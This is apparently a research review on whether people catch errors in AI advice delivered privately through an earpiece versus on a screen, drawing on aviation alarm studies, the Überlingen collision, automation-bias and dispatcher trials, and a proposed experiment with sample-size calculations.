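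People did better on both tasks with sound when the written number was at least 15 degrees from the cursor, or about 16 centimetres to one side at a viewing distance of 60 centimetres. Most monitors in an ambulance would be further than that from the patient's arm. Text in smart glasses might not be, so a display close to the wearer's line of sight is probably the strongest alternative to an earpiece.

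Preemption has two possible causes. A sudden sound may grab attention when it starts (onset preemption), or people may choose to keep listening because they would otherwise lose the message (strategic preemption). In this experiment, longer numbers did not disrupt tracking more than shorter ones, which suggests that the sudden start causes the preemption. If so, shortening a whisper to two words wouldn't stop it from distracting the wearer.

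### Speech during a conversation

Two verbal tasks compete for the same mental resources even if a person hears one and reads the other. Advice on a screen therefore still competes with a conversation, but advice through an earpiece competes more, because the person has to listen to both and one voice can drown out the other. List Apart's *Multimodal Perception When Multitasking Works* notes that this masking, along with the effort of moving one's eyes between two displays, may explain why splitting information between the senses helps at all. If so, an earpiece loses much of its advantage when the doctor starts to speak.

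Wickens adds that people can confuse similar material, such as two sets of digits. A paramedic who hears a dose from her AI assistant while the doctor reads out a blood pressure could mix up the numbers. These predictions come from research on other tasks, which did not test AI advice during a conversation.

### Alarms that busy pilots don't notice

Busy people can miss sounds. Dehais and colleagues (2014), in *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, had 28 pilots make two landings in a flight simulator. An alarm sounded during both landings, one of which also involved dangerous windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The alarm signalled a problem with the landing gear, according to Université Laval's *Des pilotes durs d'oreille* (2014). All 28 pilots noticed it in calm conditions, but 11 of them (39.3%) did not report it or react appropriately in the windshear. Only three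 of those 11 had made the calm landing first, so hearing the alarm once may have made it easier to notice again.

In *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, 13 pilots missed 57.7% of the alarms during a difficult flight in a motion simulator. Brain recordings showed a weaker early response to the alarms they missed than to those they caught. This suggests that not all the misses were cases of a pilot hearing the alarm and deciding to deal with the wind first.

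*Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness* (Callan, Gateau and colleagues, 2018) reports similar lapses in real flight. Thirteen pilots pressed a button whenever they heard a particular chirp, while an instructor gave them tasks such as landing with a simulated engine failure. The chirps were clearly audible, but pilots missed more of them when they were manoeuvring hard. The instructor handled the radio, so the pilots had no conversation to distract them.

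All three experiments used alarms, and a spoken phrase might be easier or harder to notice. A wearer who doesn't notice advice can't be misled by it, but she also misses correct warnings.

After noticing an alert, a person must also understand it and act on it. Mumaw's *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents* reviewed 46 accidents between 1998 and 2014. In the vast majority, either no alert warned the crew of the hazard or an alert did not help them enough. Mumaw sorts the failures by the step that went wrong, which could be detecting the alert, understanding it, choosing an action, setting priorities or carrying the action out. Because the review covered only accidents, it can't show how often alerts prevented one.

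### Spoken advice that pilots must obey

The traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) on airliners already gives pilots spoken advice when they have only seconds to act. It monitors nearby aircraft and announces "traffic, traffic" when one may be a threat. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

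On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, Germany's accident investigation bureau, BFU, 2004). The sequence below combines the BFU's timeline with the intervals from the accident summary *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
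| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 38 | The Tupolev begins to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing crew switch off the autopilot to follow the instruction |
| 29 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to increase their climb |

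The Tupolev crew noticed the contradiction. The BFU's cockpit voice transcript includes "It says 'climb'" and, about the controller, "He is guiding us down". The crew kept descending, and Learmount, reporting for FlightGlobal, suggests that the controller's second instruction may have confirmed their decision.

The crew overrode correct advice after comparing it with the controller's. The comparison failed because the controller was worse informed, having heard neither advisory. The Boeing crew did not report theirs until 13 seconds before impact. The override also made it dangerous for the Boeing crew to obey their advisory, since descending was safe only if the other aircraft climbed.

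Similar conflicts had occurred before the collision. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), already in preparation when the aircraft collided, describes an earlier case in which a controller's instruction contradicted an advisory. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, describes a 2001 near miss over Japan involving the same kind of contradiction, and notes that pilots were to follow TCAS under US rules, while international rules did not address the question.

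The BFU concluded that crews must follow an advisory immediately, before telling the controller. Consulting the controller first could leave too little time to avoid the other aircraft, and the system makes sense only if crews worldwide comply. Pilots can still refuse an advisory in a few cases. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL holds that advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

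### When it makes sense to remove the check

A simple formula shows when checking is worth its cost. Let p be the share of advice that is wrong, W the harm from following a wrong piece of advice, and R the harm from rejecting a right one. With the hit rate H and false-alarm rate F defined earlier, checking does more good than harm only if:

p × H × W > (1 − p) × F × R

Suppose people reject 62% of wrong advice and 38% of right advice. If one piece of advice in 1,000 is wrong, checking is worthwhile only if following wrong advice does more than about 612 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. If one in five is wrong, it needs to do only about 2.5 times as much. (These rates are invented, and the formula leaves out the time that checking takes, which counts further against it in a cockpit.)

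A rule of obedience like the one for TCAS therefore needs several conditions:

- The system is very reliable at a narrow task, and its makers have tested it on that task.
- The person has no time to check, and no better source to check against.
- Needless obedience usually does little harm, as with a brief climb.
- Other people's safety depends on everyone following the advice.
- Training and written rules settle in advance what to do when instructions conflict, including the few exceptions.

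An in-ear assistant that comments on anything a paramedic hears meets few of these conditions, so a shortage of time alone does not justify obeying it. The assistant can make many kinds of error, and the paramedic may have better evidence in front of her, such as the patient's pills. Nobody else is relying on her to obey it, and obeying a false claim about a blood thinner could do serious harm.

### Alerts to emergency dispatchers

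In the Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts by Blomberg and colleagues, emergency dispatchers, unlike pilots, were free to ignore their AI system. The model updated its estimate every second, and a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen in a randomly chosen half of suspected cases. According to multiple resource theory, a screen should work better than speech here because the dispatcher is already listening to the caller.

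The alerts made little difference. Among 654 calls that turned out to involve a cardiac arrest, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with the alerts and 90.5% without them (p = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the model had flagged the arrests about 20 seconds earlier. They gave resuscitation instructions in 64.8% of the calls with alerts and 61.9% without.

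Blomberg and colleagues attribute this to dispatchers not following the alerts, which would be understandable, since about four in five were false. But there was also little room for improvement. Dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point gain the researchers planned the trial to detect.

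*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review by Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), found only one other randomised trial of AI in emergency dispatch. That trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,245 occasions when Swedish dispatchers had one ambulance available and at least two low-priority patients waiting. A dispatcher pressed a button to compare the patients, and in about half of cases the screen marked the patient the model rated most at risk.

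With the mark, dispatchers sent the ambulance to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% without it (p = 0.047). Choosing at random would have done so 55.7% of the time. Dispatchers also decided faster with the mark, in a median of 96 seconds instead of 202. Just changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data could make the gain in accuracy non-significant. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high.

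Dispatchers who could see the mark followed it 80.9% of the time. Following it every time would have raised their accuracy to 72.2%, so when they overrode the model, its choice was right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs. The mark's colour showed whether the model's confidence was high or low. The model's choices were right 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low, but dispatchers followed them almost equally often (81.7% and 80.3%).

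## What changes when nobody else can hear the advice?

People seem to follow an AI's advice a little more often when nobody can see them doing it, and they don't get any better at choosing when to follow it. Participants in these experiments saw the advice on a screen. No known experiment has compared private and public advice from an AI voice.

When only the wearer can hear the advice, colleagues can't object to it. Privacy could also affect error-catching because the wearer may never have to justify following the advice, and because when she repeats it, other people can't tell whether they are hearing her judgment or the AI's.

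Other people can still catch an error in private advice if the wearer repeats it aloud. If the paramedic tells the doctor that the patient takes a blood thinner, the patient's daughter can hear the claim and correct it. But if the paramedic silently decides not to give a drug because of the advice, nobody else hears the claim that led to the decision.

### Would a colleague have caught the error?

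A second person doesn't reliably catch an automated system's errors, even when both people can see everything it displays. The main evidence comes from experiments that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA.

Students flew a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker, and an automated aid prompted them on the screen. They knew the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate. During the session, the aid gave six wrong instructions and no prompt for six other events.

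In the first experiment, 80 students flew either with or without the aid. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not report, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the screen showed them the correct information.

In the second experiment, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the instruments, but also had to solve multiplication problems. Pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either type than people flying alone. Overall, crews followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events.

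With only 48 crews of each kind, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. But the result makes it unlikely that the two students acted as independent checks on the aid. Suppose a person working alone follows half of the six wrong instructions. If two people checked separately and either could prevent a mistake, they would follow only a quarter, or 1.5 instead of 3. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of that size.

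One possible reason is that people make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites earlier research in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as individuals when watching a screen for brief flashes.

Another of Skitka's experiments suggests why a second person might add so little. Seventy students read about a plane whose computer indicated a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other. When the students knew how reliable each source was, they generally chose the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that people in the flight simulator followed wrong instructions mainly because they didn't check the gauges, rather than because they saw the gauges and dismissed them. If so, a colleague who also doesn't check the gauges won't catch the error.

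So putting the advice on a shared display isn't enough to get its errors caught, and making it private may do little harm if colleagues would only have watched passively. Privacy should do more harm when someone nearby knows something the wearer doesn't. Skitka's co-pilots had the same instruments as the pilots, whereas the patient's daughter knows what medication her father takes without having to check.

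### Trained challenge and response

Airlines train pilots to use their teammates' opinions and abilities, rather than relying on the mere presence of a second pilot. Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe this training, called crew resource management, which airlines adopted after a series of accidents in which investigators found the crew at fault. Medicine has since adopted it too.

In a challenge-and-response routine, one person asks about a specific item, and the other has to look at it and answer before the two continue. Skitka's co-pilots had a general duty to monitor the instruments but no such routine. The routine might work better because it gives someone a definite moment to look, but none of Skitka's experiments tested it. A related NASA study found that automation bias persisted in crews of two professional pilots, but it did not compare them with pilots flying alone.

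Skitka taught some of the students that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and showed half of the crews the word "Verify" beside each one, but neither measure significantly reduced errors. Teaching students about the two types of error and how to avoid them reduced only one type. Crews with this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

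When advice comes through an earpiece, a colleague can challenge it only if the wearer repeats it aloud and says where it came from. Even then, someone has to act on the challenge. At Überlingen, the Tupolev crew kept descending after one of them had challenged the instruction to descend.

### Does having to justify a decision help?

Some experiments suggest that people catch more errors when they expect to answer for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made some participants accountable for their accuracy or overall performance while they monitored an automated system. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reports that the accountable participants made fewer omission and commission errors.

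In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Similarly, in Skitka's first flight experiment, students who felt more strongly that the aid had relieved them of responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (r = 0.66), but the feeling may not have caused the errors.

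The paramedic is still responsible for what she tells the doctor when the advice comes through an earpiece. But she may never be asked why she believed the assistant, because nobody else knows that it spoke. If the advice were recorded, someone could ask her later. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), which concluded that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide. So a record might make the paramedic more careful, but only if she knows beforehand that someone will review it.

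Wilkins tested whether accountability works when no authority figure is in the room. Forty people played a game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the rest believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their actions. The experiment didn't measure whether people caught errors.

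### Following advice in private and in public

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) reports the best test of privacy itself, a field experiment that hired 450 American freelancers to categorise images. They gave a first answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. A human resources specialist would help decide which of them got a second job at twice the pay.

In the private condition, the specialist saw only how accurate each worker's final answers were. In the public condition, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew what the specialist would see and that the specialist was looking for people who would be accurate on the same task with the same kind of help.

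| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Answers switched to the AI's | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing when to switch. In signal detection terms, visibility seems to have shifted their criterion towards rejecting advice without improving their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell good advice from bad.

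Privacy raised accuracy in Almog's experiment because the AI's advice was good enough that people did better when they followed more of it. With a worse AI, following more of the advice would have let more errors through. Workers in both conditions were accountable for their accuracy, so the experiment tested the effect of being seen using AI rather than the effect of accountability. Being seen only made people more reluctant to take the AI's advice, whereas research on accountability suggests that holding people responsible for being right can make them check more carefully.

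Workers apparently feared that relying on the AI would make them look unsure of themselves. After the task, they chose which of their traits the employer should praise in public feedback. When the feedback would also reveal how much they had used the AI, the share who chose confidence in their own judgment more than doubled. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good track record didn't make them more willing to use the AI.

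In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), Almog found that people took less of the AI's advice when they were observed, even when this could not affect their pay or reputation.

Privacy seems most likely to help people reject bad advice when they expect criticism for ignoring the AI, as in a hospital that wants its staff to follow a system it has paid for. Almog's workers were concerned about looking dependent on the AI, so the experiment didn't test this. A paramedic with that concern might follow her assistant more in private, but she might follow it less if she worried about being seen to disobey it.

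### Reasons to hide the advice

The fear of looking bad for using AI has some basis. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. People who used AI at work expected others to think less of their competence and motivation, and others did judge them that way. In an earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), people rated employees who got help from AI as lazier, less diligent and less competent than those who got other help or none. In a hiring task, people who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire those who did.

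In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers assessed identical code but rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average when they believed the engineer had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. Doctors may face a similar penalty, since Almog cites a study in which physicians thought colleagues who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills.

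Almog's workers penalised AI use too when they returned for the second job and rated one another. Adopting three more of the AI's recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than getting one answer wrong, even though the raters' pay depended only on picking someone accurate.

Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, found that people criticized others much less for using AI for practical or technical work than for social tasks. So a paramedic might not mind colleagues knowing that an AI assistant had suggested a dose, but might prefer to hide that it had told her how to comfort the patient's daughter.

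These studies show that people have a reason to hide AI advice, but not how often they do. Reif told PsyPost, in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, that industry surveys suggested people were hiding their AI use at work. An earpiece makes AI advice easy to hide, even during a conversation.

### What listeners notice

People are poor at noticing that someone is speaking another person's words. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had children of 11 and 12 repeat what he told them through an earpiece while teachers interviewed them, and none of the teachers realised. Milgram called such a pair a "cyranoid", after the play in which Cyrano de Bergerac gives another man the words to court a woman.

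In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) replaced the hidden person with a chatbot. A researcher read the chatbot's replies into a microphone, and a trained speaker repeated them to someone sitting opposite. Other participants read the replies on a screen.

| What participants concluded | Replies on a screen | Replies from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly told a human's replies from a chatbot's | 21 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
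| Thought that a person was only imitating a chatbot | 11 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
| Sensed a computer when nobody had mentioned one | 14 of 21 | 3 of 20 |

The condition in the last row is the closest to an in-ear assistant, because those participants thought they were just meeting a stranger. Fifteen of the 20 who met a person suspected acting or a script, and some thought the experiment was about shyness or disability. They attributed the strange conversation to the speaker rather than to a machine. They also felt less comfortable than people who read the replies.

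The chatbots were primitive by current standards, and the replies typically took four to six seconds. A fluent assistant that whispers a few words would give listeners much less to notice.

These experiments suggest that a doctor who hears "on anticoagulants" in the paramedic's voice will assume she asked about the patient's medication or saw the pills. The doctor then has less reason to ask how she knows, which is the question most likely to expose the mistake. The experiments don't show whether wearers catch errors, because the speakers' job was to repeat everything they heard.

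Telling listeners about the AI might help. The participants in the first row knew that one of the two speakers was relaying a chatbot's words, and most could tell which. A doctor who knows that the paramedic wears an AI assistant could ask whether a claim came from her or the AI. But the social penalty for using AI gives the paramedic a reason not to mention the assistant.

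## Has private spoken AI advice been tested against advice on a screen?

No known experiment has planted errors in AI advice and compared how often people catch them when the advice is spoken privately and when it is shown on a screen. Researchers have built assistants that whisper to their wearers, but they have mostly tested whether the help is useful. Other researchers have planted errors in spoken answers, but their participants had no deadline and only had to judge the answers.

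### An assistant that whispers during a conversation

The *LlamaPIE* prototype is the closest known system to the paramedic's earpiece. Chen and colleagues built it with two language models: one controls when it speaks, and the other generates what it says.

Software turns the conversation into text and marks every half-second of silence. At each silence, a small model predicts whether the wearer needs help. If it predicts a need, a model about eight times larger uses the conversation so far and stored notes about the wearer to write one to three words, or nothing. In transcripts of 100 practice job interviews, the small model predicted a need for help 222 times, and the larger one wrote something 101 of those times.

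Fifteen people tried the system. They spent a few minutes memorising a text on a subject such as quantum mechanics or the life of a fictional person, then answered one easy and two difficult questions about it in conversation. Everyone did this without help, with the system's whispers, and with GPT-4o open on a web page, using a different text each time. Five people also asked GPT-4o questions aloud and heard short answers through the headset.

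| Help | Correct answers | Average seconds before answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 3.3 |
| Unrequested whispers | 86.7% | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o on a web page | 88.9% | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o by voice (five people) | Not reported separately | 11.7 |

Chen and colleagues say people strongly preferred the whispers to both no help and help on request, but the results they report are ratings of disruption rather than a vote on which option people preferred. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the whispers 2.4 for disrupting the conversation and the web page 4.7.

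The whispers probably saved time because people didn't have to ask for them, not because they were spoken. People who asked GPT-4o by voice took almost as long as those who used the web page. Comparing the whispers with the web page therefore doesn't isolate the effect of speech.

The researchers didn't deliberately give wrong advice. Some whispers may have been wrong by accident, but the results don't show how often, or whether people repeated the errors. The main quality score measures whether a whisper was relevant and whether the wearer used it, so a plausible but wrong name could get full marks if the wearer repeated it immediately. People took only 1.6 seconds longer to answer with whispers than without help, including the time spent hearing the whisper, so they can't have done much checking.

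### Wearables that assess what other people say

*Wearable Reasoner* (Danry, 2020) tested a device that listens to an argument and tells the wearer whether it comes with evidence. One version only labelled each claim as supported or unsupported, while another also gave some of the supporting evidence. Participants heard arguments about divisive issues and rated how reasonable each one was, how much they agreed with it, and how willing they would be to donate to an organisation that backed the claim. When the device also gave evidence, participants found supported claims more reasonable than unsupported ones and agreed with them more.

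The experiment compared two kinds of feedback from the device, not speech with a screen. It also didn't set out to test how wearers respond to wrong labels. *Trust Me, I'm an AI* reports an average accuracy of 90.5% for the system, so about one label in ten would be wrong. MIT Media Lab's project description, *Wearable Reasoner*, presents explanations as a way to prevent overreliance. To test that, researchers would have to include wrong labels and see whether people rejected them.

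*Feeling the Facts* (Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues, 2026) tested a later wearable whose advice included deliberate errors. The device is a smartwatch that buzzes when someone makes a false claim and shows a short explanation that disappears after a few seconds. This advice is private, brief and arrives as the wearer is judging the claim, but the wearer reads it rather than hearing it.

The researchers had 34 students and university staff view two sets of eight video clips, one set with the watch and one without. They scripted the buzzes so that the watch was wrong about roughly one clip in eight. Afterwards, people rated their belief in the false claims at 2.4 out of 7 with the watch and 3.9 without it.

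The watch also influenced people when it wrongly buzzed at a true claim. Belief in that claim fell by about 1 point, while belief in the other true claims rose by about 1.5. A correct buzz lowered belief in a false claim by about 1.5 points, so the wrong buzzes were almost as persuasive as the right ones. But when the watch missed a false claim, belief in that claim hardly changed, so people don't seem to have taken silence as a sign that it was true. One participant with a background in physics wondered why the watch hadn't buzzed at a claim about a car that runs on radio waves.

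These findings come from only 31 wrong buzzes and 14 missed claims. Each video contained one or two errors, so the results may depend on the particular claims.

Gupta and colleagues also report that people made about ten attempts to verify claims with the watch and five without it. However, the count includes every glance at the watch, and reading the watch's verdict doesn't check whether it is right. The watch buzzed three to five times per video, so glances alone could explain most of the increase. People could also pause the video and search the web, which a paramedic on the radio can't do.

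### Planted errors in speech and on a screen

González and colleagues, like Gaiser and Utz, compared planted errors in speech and on a screen, but their participants were simply listening or reading.

In two experiments reported in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) had 1,222 people hear information from a voice assistant, watch a chatbot type it out, or read it as an encyclopedia entry. Half of the topics contained factual errors or contradictions. People then rated how credible the information was.

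In both experiments, listeners rated accurate and inaccurate information more similarly than people who read the encyclopedia entry did (p < 0.001 and p = 0.008). People who watched the chatbot type did better than listeners in the first experiment (p = 0.02), but in the second they did about as badly as listeners (p = 0.665) and worse than people who read the entry (p = 0.029).

The second result suggests that text can also make errors harder to notice when it appears as if someone is typing it. Anderl and colleagues think this is because people treat the chatbot as a conversation partner and assume it is telling the truth. If so, an experiment comparing an earpiece with a chatbot could find little difference even if people miss more errors with both than with ordinary text.

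### An experiment that could answer the question

In a suitable experiment, each participant could play a paramedic. They would watch a recorded interview with a patient, and then a doctor would ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient takes a blood thinner. The AI would give its advice as the doctor finished speaking. The interview would always contain the answer, so people could in principle catch every error.

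The basic design would have eight groups. Half would hear the advice and half would read it. Within each half, the groups would differ in whether people had a deadline and whether they received the advice privately or shared it with a partner. The partner should know the advice but stay silent. If the partner could speak, a difference between private and shared advice could arise because participants behave differently when someone else knows the advice or because the partner catches the error. Researchers could let the partner speak in a later experiment.

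The words should be the same in every group, and the advice should begin at the same moment. The deadline should run from that moment too, since a doctor won't wait longer because the assistant speaks slowly. Speech would then leave less time for checking than text, which is part of the effect of using an earpiece. To find out whether listening matters apart from this lost time, researchers could add two more kinds of text:

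| How the advice arrives | At the pace of speech | Words vanish | By ear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | No | No | No |
| Text that appears word by word and stays | Yes | No | No |
| Text that appears word by word and vanishes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Speech | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each row differs from the one above it in only one respect, so comparing neighbouring rows separates the effects of pace, transience and listening.

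The AI should be wrong at a known rate, such as one time in four. In the experiment by Robbemond and colleagues, where the AI was always right, people labelled the credibility of claims correctly 55.6% of the time with audio explanations, 47.2% with text and 34.1% with no AI. They could have done better with audio just by agreeing with the AI more often. (The difference between audio and text could also be due to chance.)

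A test of how well people catch AI errors needs to include right advice as well as wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment comparing ways of presenting AI advice, the AI was wrong in 25% of cases. People overrode it in 30.5% of all cases, but the AI had been right in more than two-thirds of those overrides. They rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they were poor at telling the two apart (d′ of about 0.31). The interfaces changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told right advice from wrong.

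Researchers also need to know how often people would make the same mistakes without the AI's advice. For each question, they could randomly assign participants to get correct advice, wrong advice or no advice, so that nobody has to commit to an answer before the advice arrives.

### Why everyone should answer in the same way

Participants should press the same two buttons whether they hear or read the advice. If listeners answered aloud and readers clicked, any difference could come from how they answered.

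In a small experiment, thirty people played a game in which they repeatedly chose between two leprechauns and tried to avoid the one more likely to steal their gold. In one version they saw the leprechauns and clicked on one, and in the other they heard a description and spoke their choice. People switched between leprechauns slightly more often in the voice version (p = 0.05). The researchers attributed this to noisier choices rather than a different way of learning, although some of their statistics don't match their description. Speech recognition may have contributed, because some people had to repeat their answers. The experiment can't show that speaking caused the noise, because the voice version also changed how people received information.

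Even a little noise in the recorded answers could look like a large loss of judgment. Readers in the Moses experiment had a d′ of about 1.96, from a hit rate of 53% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. If the equipment had recorded one answer in ten as its opposite, the rates would have been about 52% and 12%, and d′ would have fallen to about 1.2. Readers would then have seemed worse at catching errors than listeners, whose d′ was 1.57, even though the readers' judgment hadn't changed.

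### How many people would it take?

A reasonable guide to the size of the effect is the Moses experiment, in which readers caught 53% of errors and listeners 43%. If each person makes one decision about one piece of wrong advice, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.53 and 0.43, the formula gives about 390 people per group, or 780 in total.

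Researchers would need more people to show that listening lowers error detection more under a deadline. Suppose listening lowers detection by 10 percentage points without a deadline and by 20 points with one. Researchers would have to estimate both effects and subtract one from the other. This comparison uses four groups instead of two, so it has about twice as much random variation. It requires about 775 people per group, or 3,100 in total. If the effects differed by only 5 points, it would require about four times as many.

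Researchers would have to compare all eight groups to test whether the deadline's extra effect on listeners depends on privacy. Detecting a 10-point difference would then take about 1,550 people per group, or 12,400 in total.

Giving each person many decisions greatly reduces these numbers, but not in proportion to the number of decisions. Someone who misses one error is more likely to miss another, so ten answers from one person provide less information than single answers from ten people. If m is the number of wrong suggestions each person receives and r is the correlation between their answers, researchers can multiply the number of people by:

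[1 + (m − 1) × r] ÷ m

The table assumes a correlation of 0.2, which is only illustrative, and rounds to the nearest five.

| Wrong suggestions per person | People per group to detect 53% against 43% | People per group to detect a 10-point difference between two effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 775 |
| 5 | 140 | 280 |
| 10 | 110 | 215 |
| 20 | 95 | 185 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few errors. If the AI is wrong one time in four, participants encounter ten errors in 40 suggestions, which is manageable in one session, but if it is wrong one time in twenty, they need to judge 200. Researchers might still want to test a low error rate, because frequent errors could make participants unusually suspicious.

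The experiment would also need many different errors. If every participant heard the same two, researchers couldn't tell whether the result applied to other errors, even with thousands of participants. The analysis should therefore account for differences between errors as well as between people.

Testing the same people with both speech and text would further reduce the number of participants needed, because each person would serve as their own comparison. But habits can carry over from one condition to the next, as they did when Swaroop's participants kept hurrying after the timer was gone and when people in the Moses experiment read before they listened. Separate groups would avoid this problem.

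Small user studies can show that a device works and that people are willing to use it, but they are unlikely to detect a 10-point change in how often people catch errors. With 15 people in each of two groups and one error per person, a study would have 80% power only if the groups' rates of catching errors differed by about 50 percentage points. If it found no significant difference, speech could still be considerably worse or better than a screen.

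## Which ways of giving advice help people catch its errors?

The clearest improvement came when researchers paid people for right answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. People then rejected more of an AI's wrong advice and followed more of its right advice. Showing sources had a similar but smaller effect. Several other measures only made people accept more advice or less advice overall, whether or not it was right. Almost all of this evidence comes from studies of on-screen advice with no deadline, so most of what follows about earpieces is inference.

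### Rewards and immediate feedback

Shaw and Nave tested rewards and feedback in their third experiment, which used the same kind of puzzles and optional chatbot as their experiment on time pressure. Of the 450 participants, 238 earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right. The other 212 got no reward or feedback.

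| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected, after opening the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right advice followed, after opening the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Approximate d′ | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Approximate c | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

With rewards and feedback, people got much better at telling right advice from wrong (sensitivity, d′), while their overall tendency to reject advice (criterion, c) changed only a little. Without rewards and feedback, they rejected wrong advice hardly more often than right advice (20.0% compared with 12.4%).

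Part of the improvement probably came from people getting better at the puzzles, since accuracy without the chatbot also rose by about 22 percentage points. People who know the answer can easily see that the advice is wrong. We can't tell from the experiment whether the money or the feedback mattered more, because the same people got both. Even with both, they still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

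Feedback like this requires someone to know the right answer at once. The assistant can't supply it when its own advice is wrong, and a paramedic may not find out for hours, if ever. In a simulation, trainers know the answers, so they could plant errors in an assistant's advice and tell trainees after each decision whether they had caught one. No known study has tested whether the benefit would last once the feedback stopped.

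### Judging before hearing the advice

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed it from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors pause before acting on their first impression.

In one study, 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In some versions of the task, people saw its advice and a short explanation immediately. In others, they had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or press a button before seeing the advice.

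When the AI chose the wrong ingredient to remove, people agreed with it 64% of the time if they saw the advice immediately and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate advice and 27% of the time with cognitive forcing, compared with 49% for people without an AI. Cognitive forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

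Overall, people found the right ingredient about equally often with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% with forcing. So forcing also seems to have made people reject some good advice.

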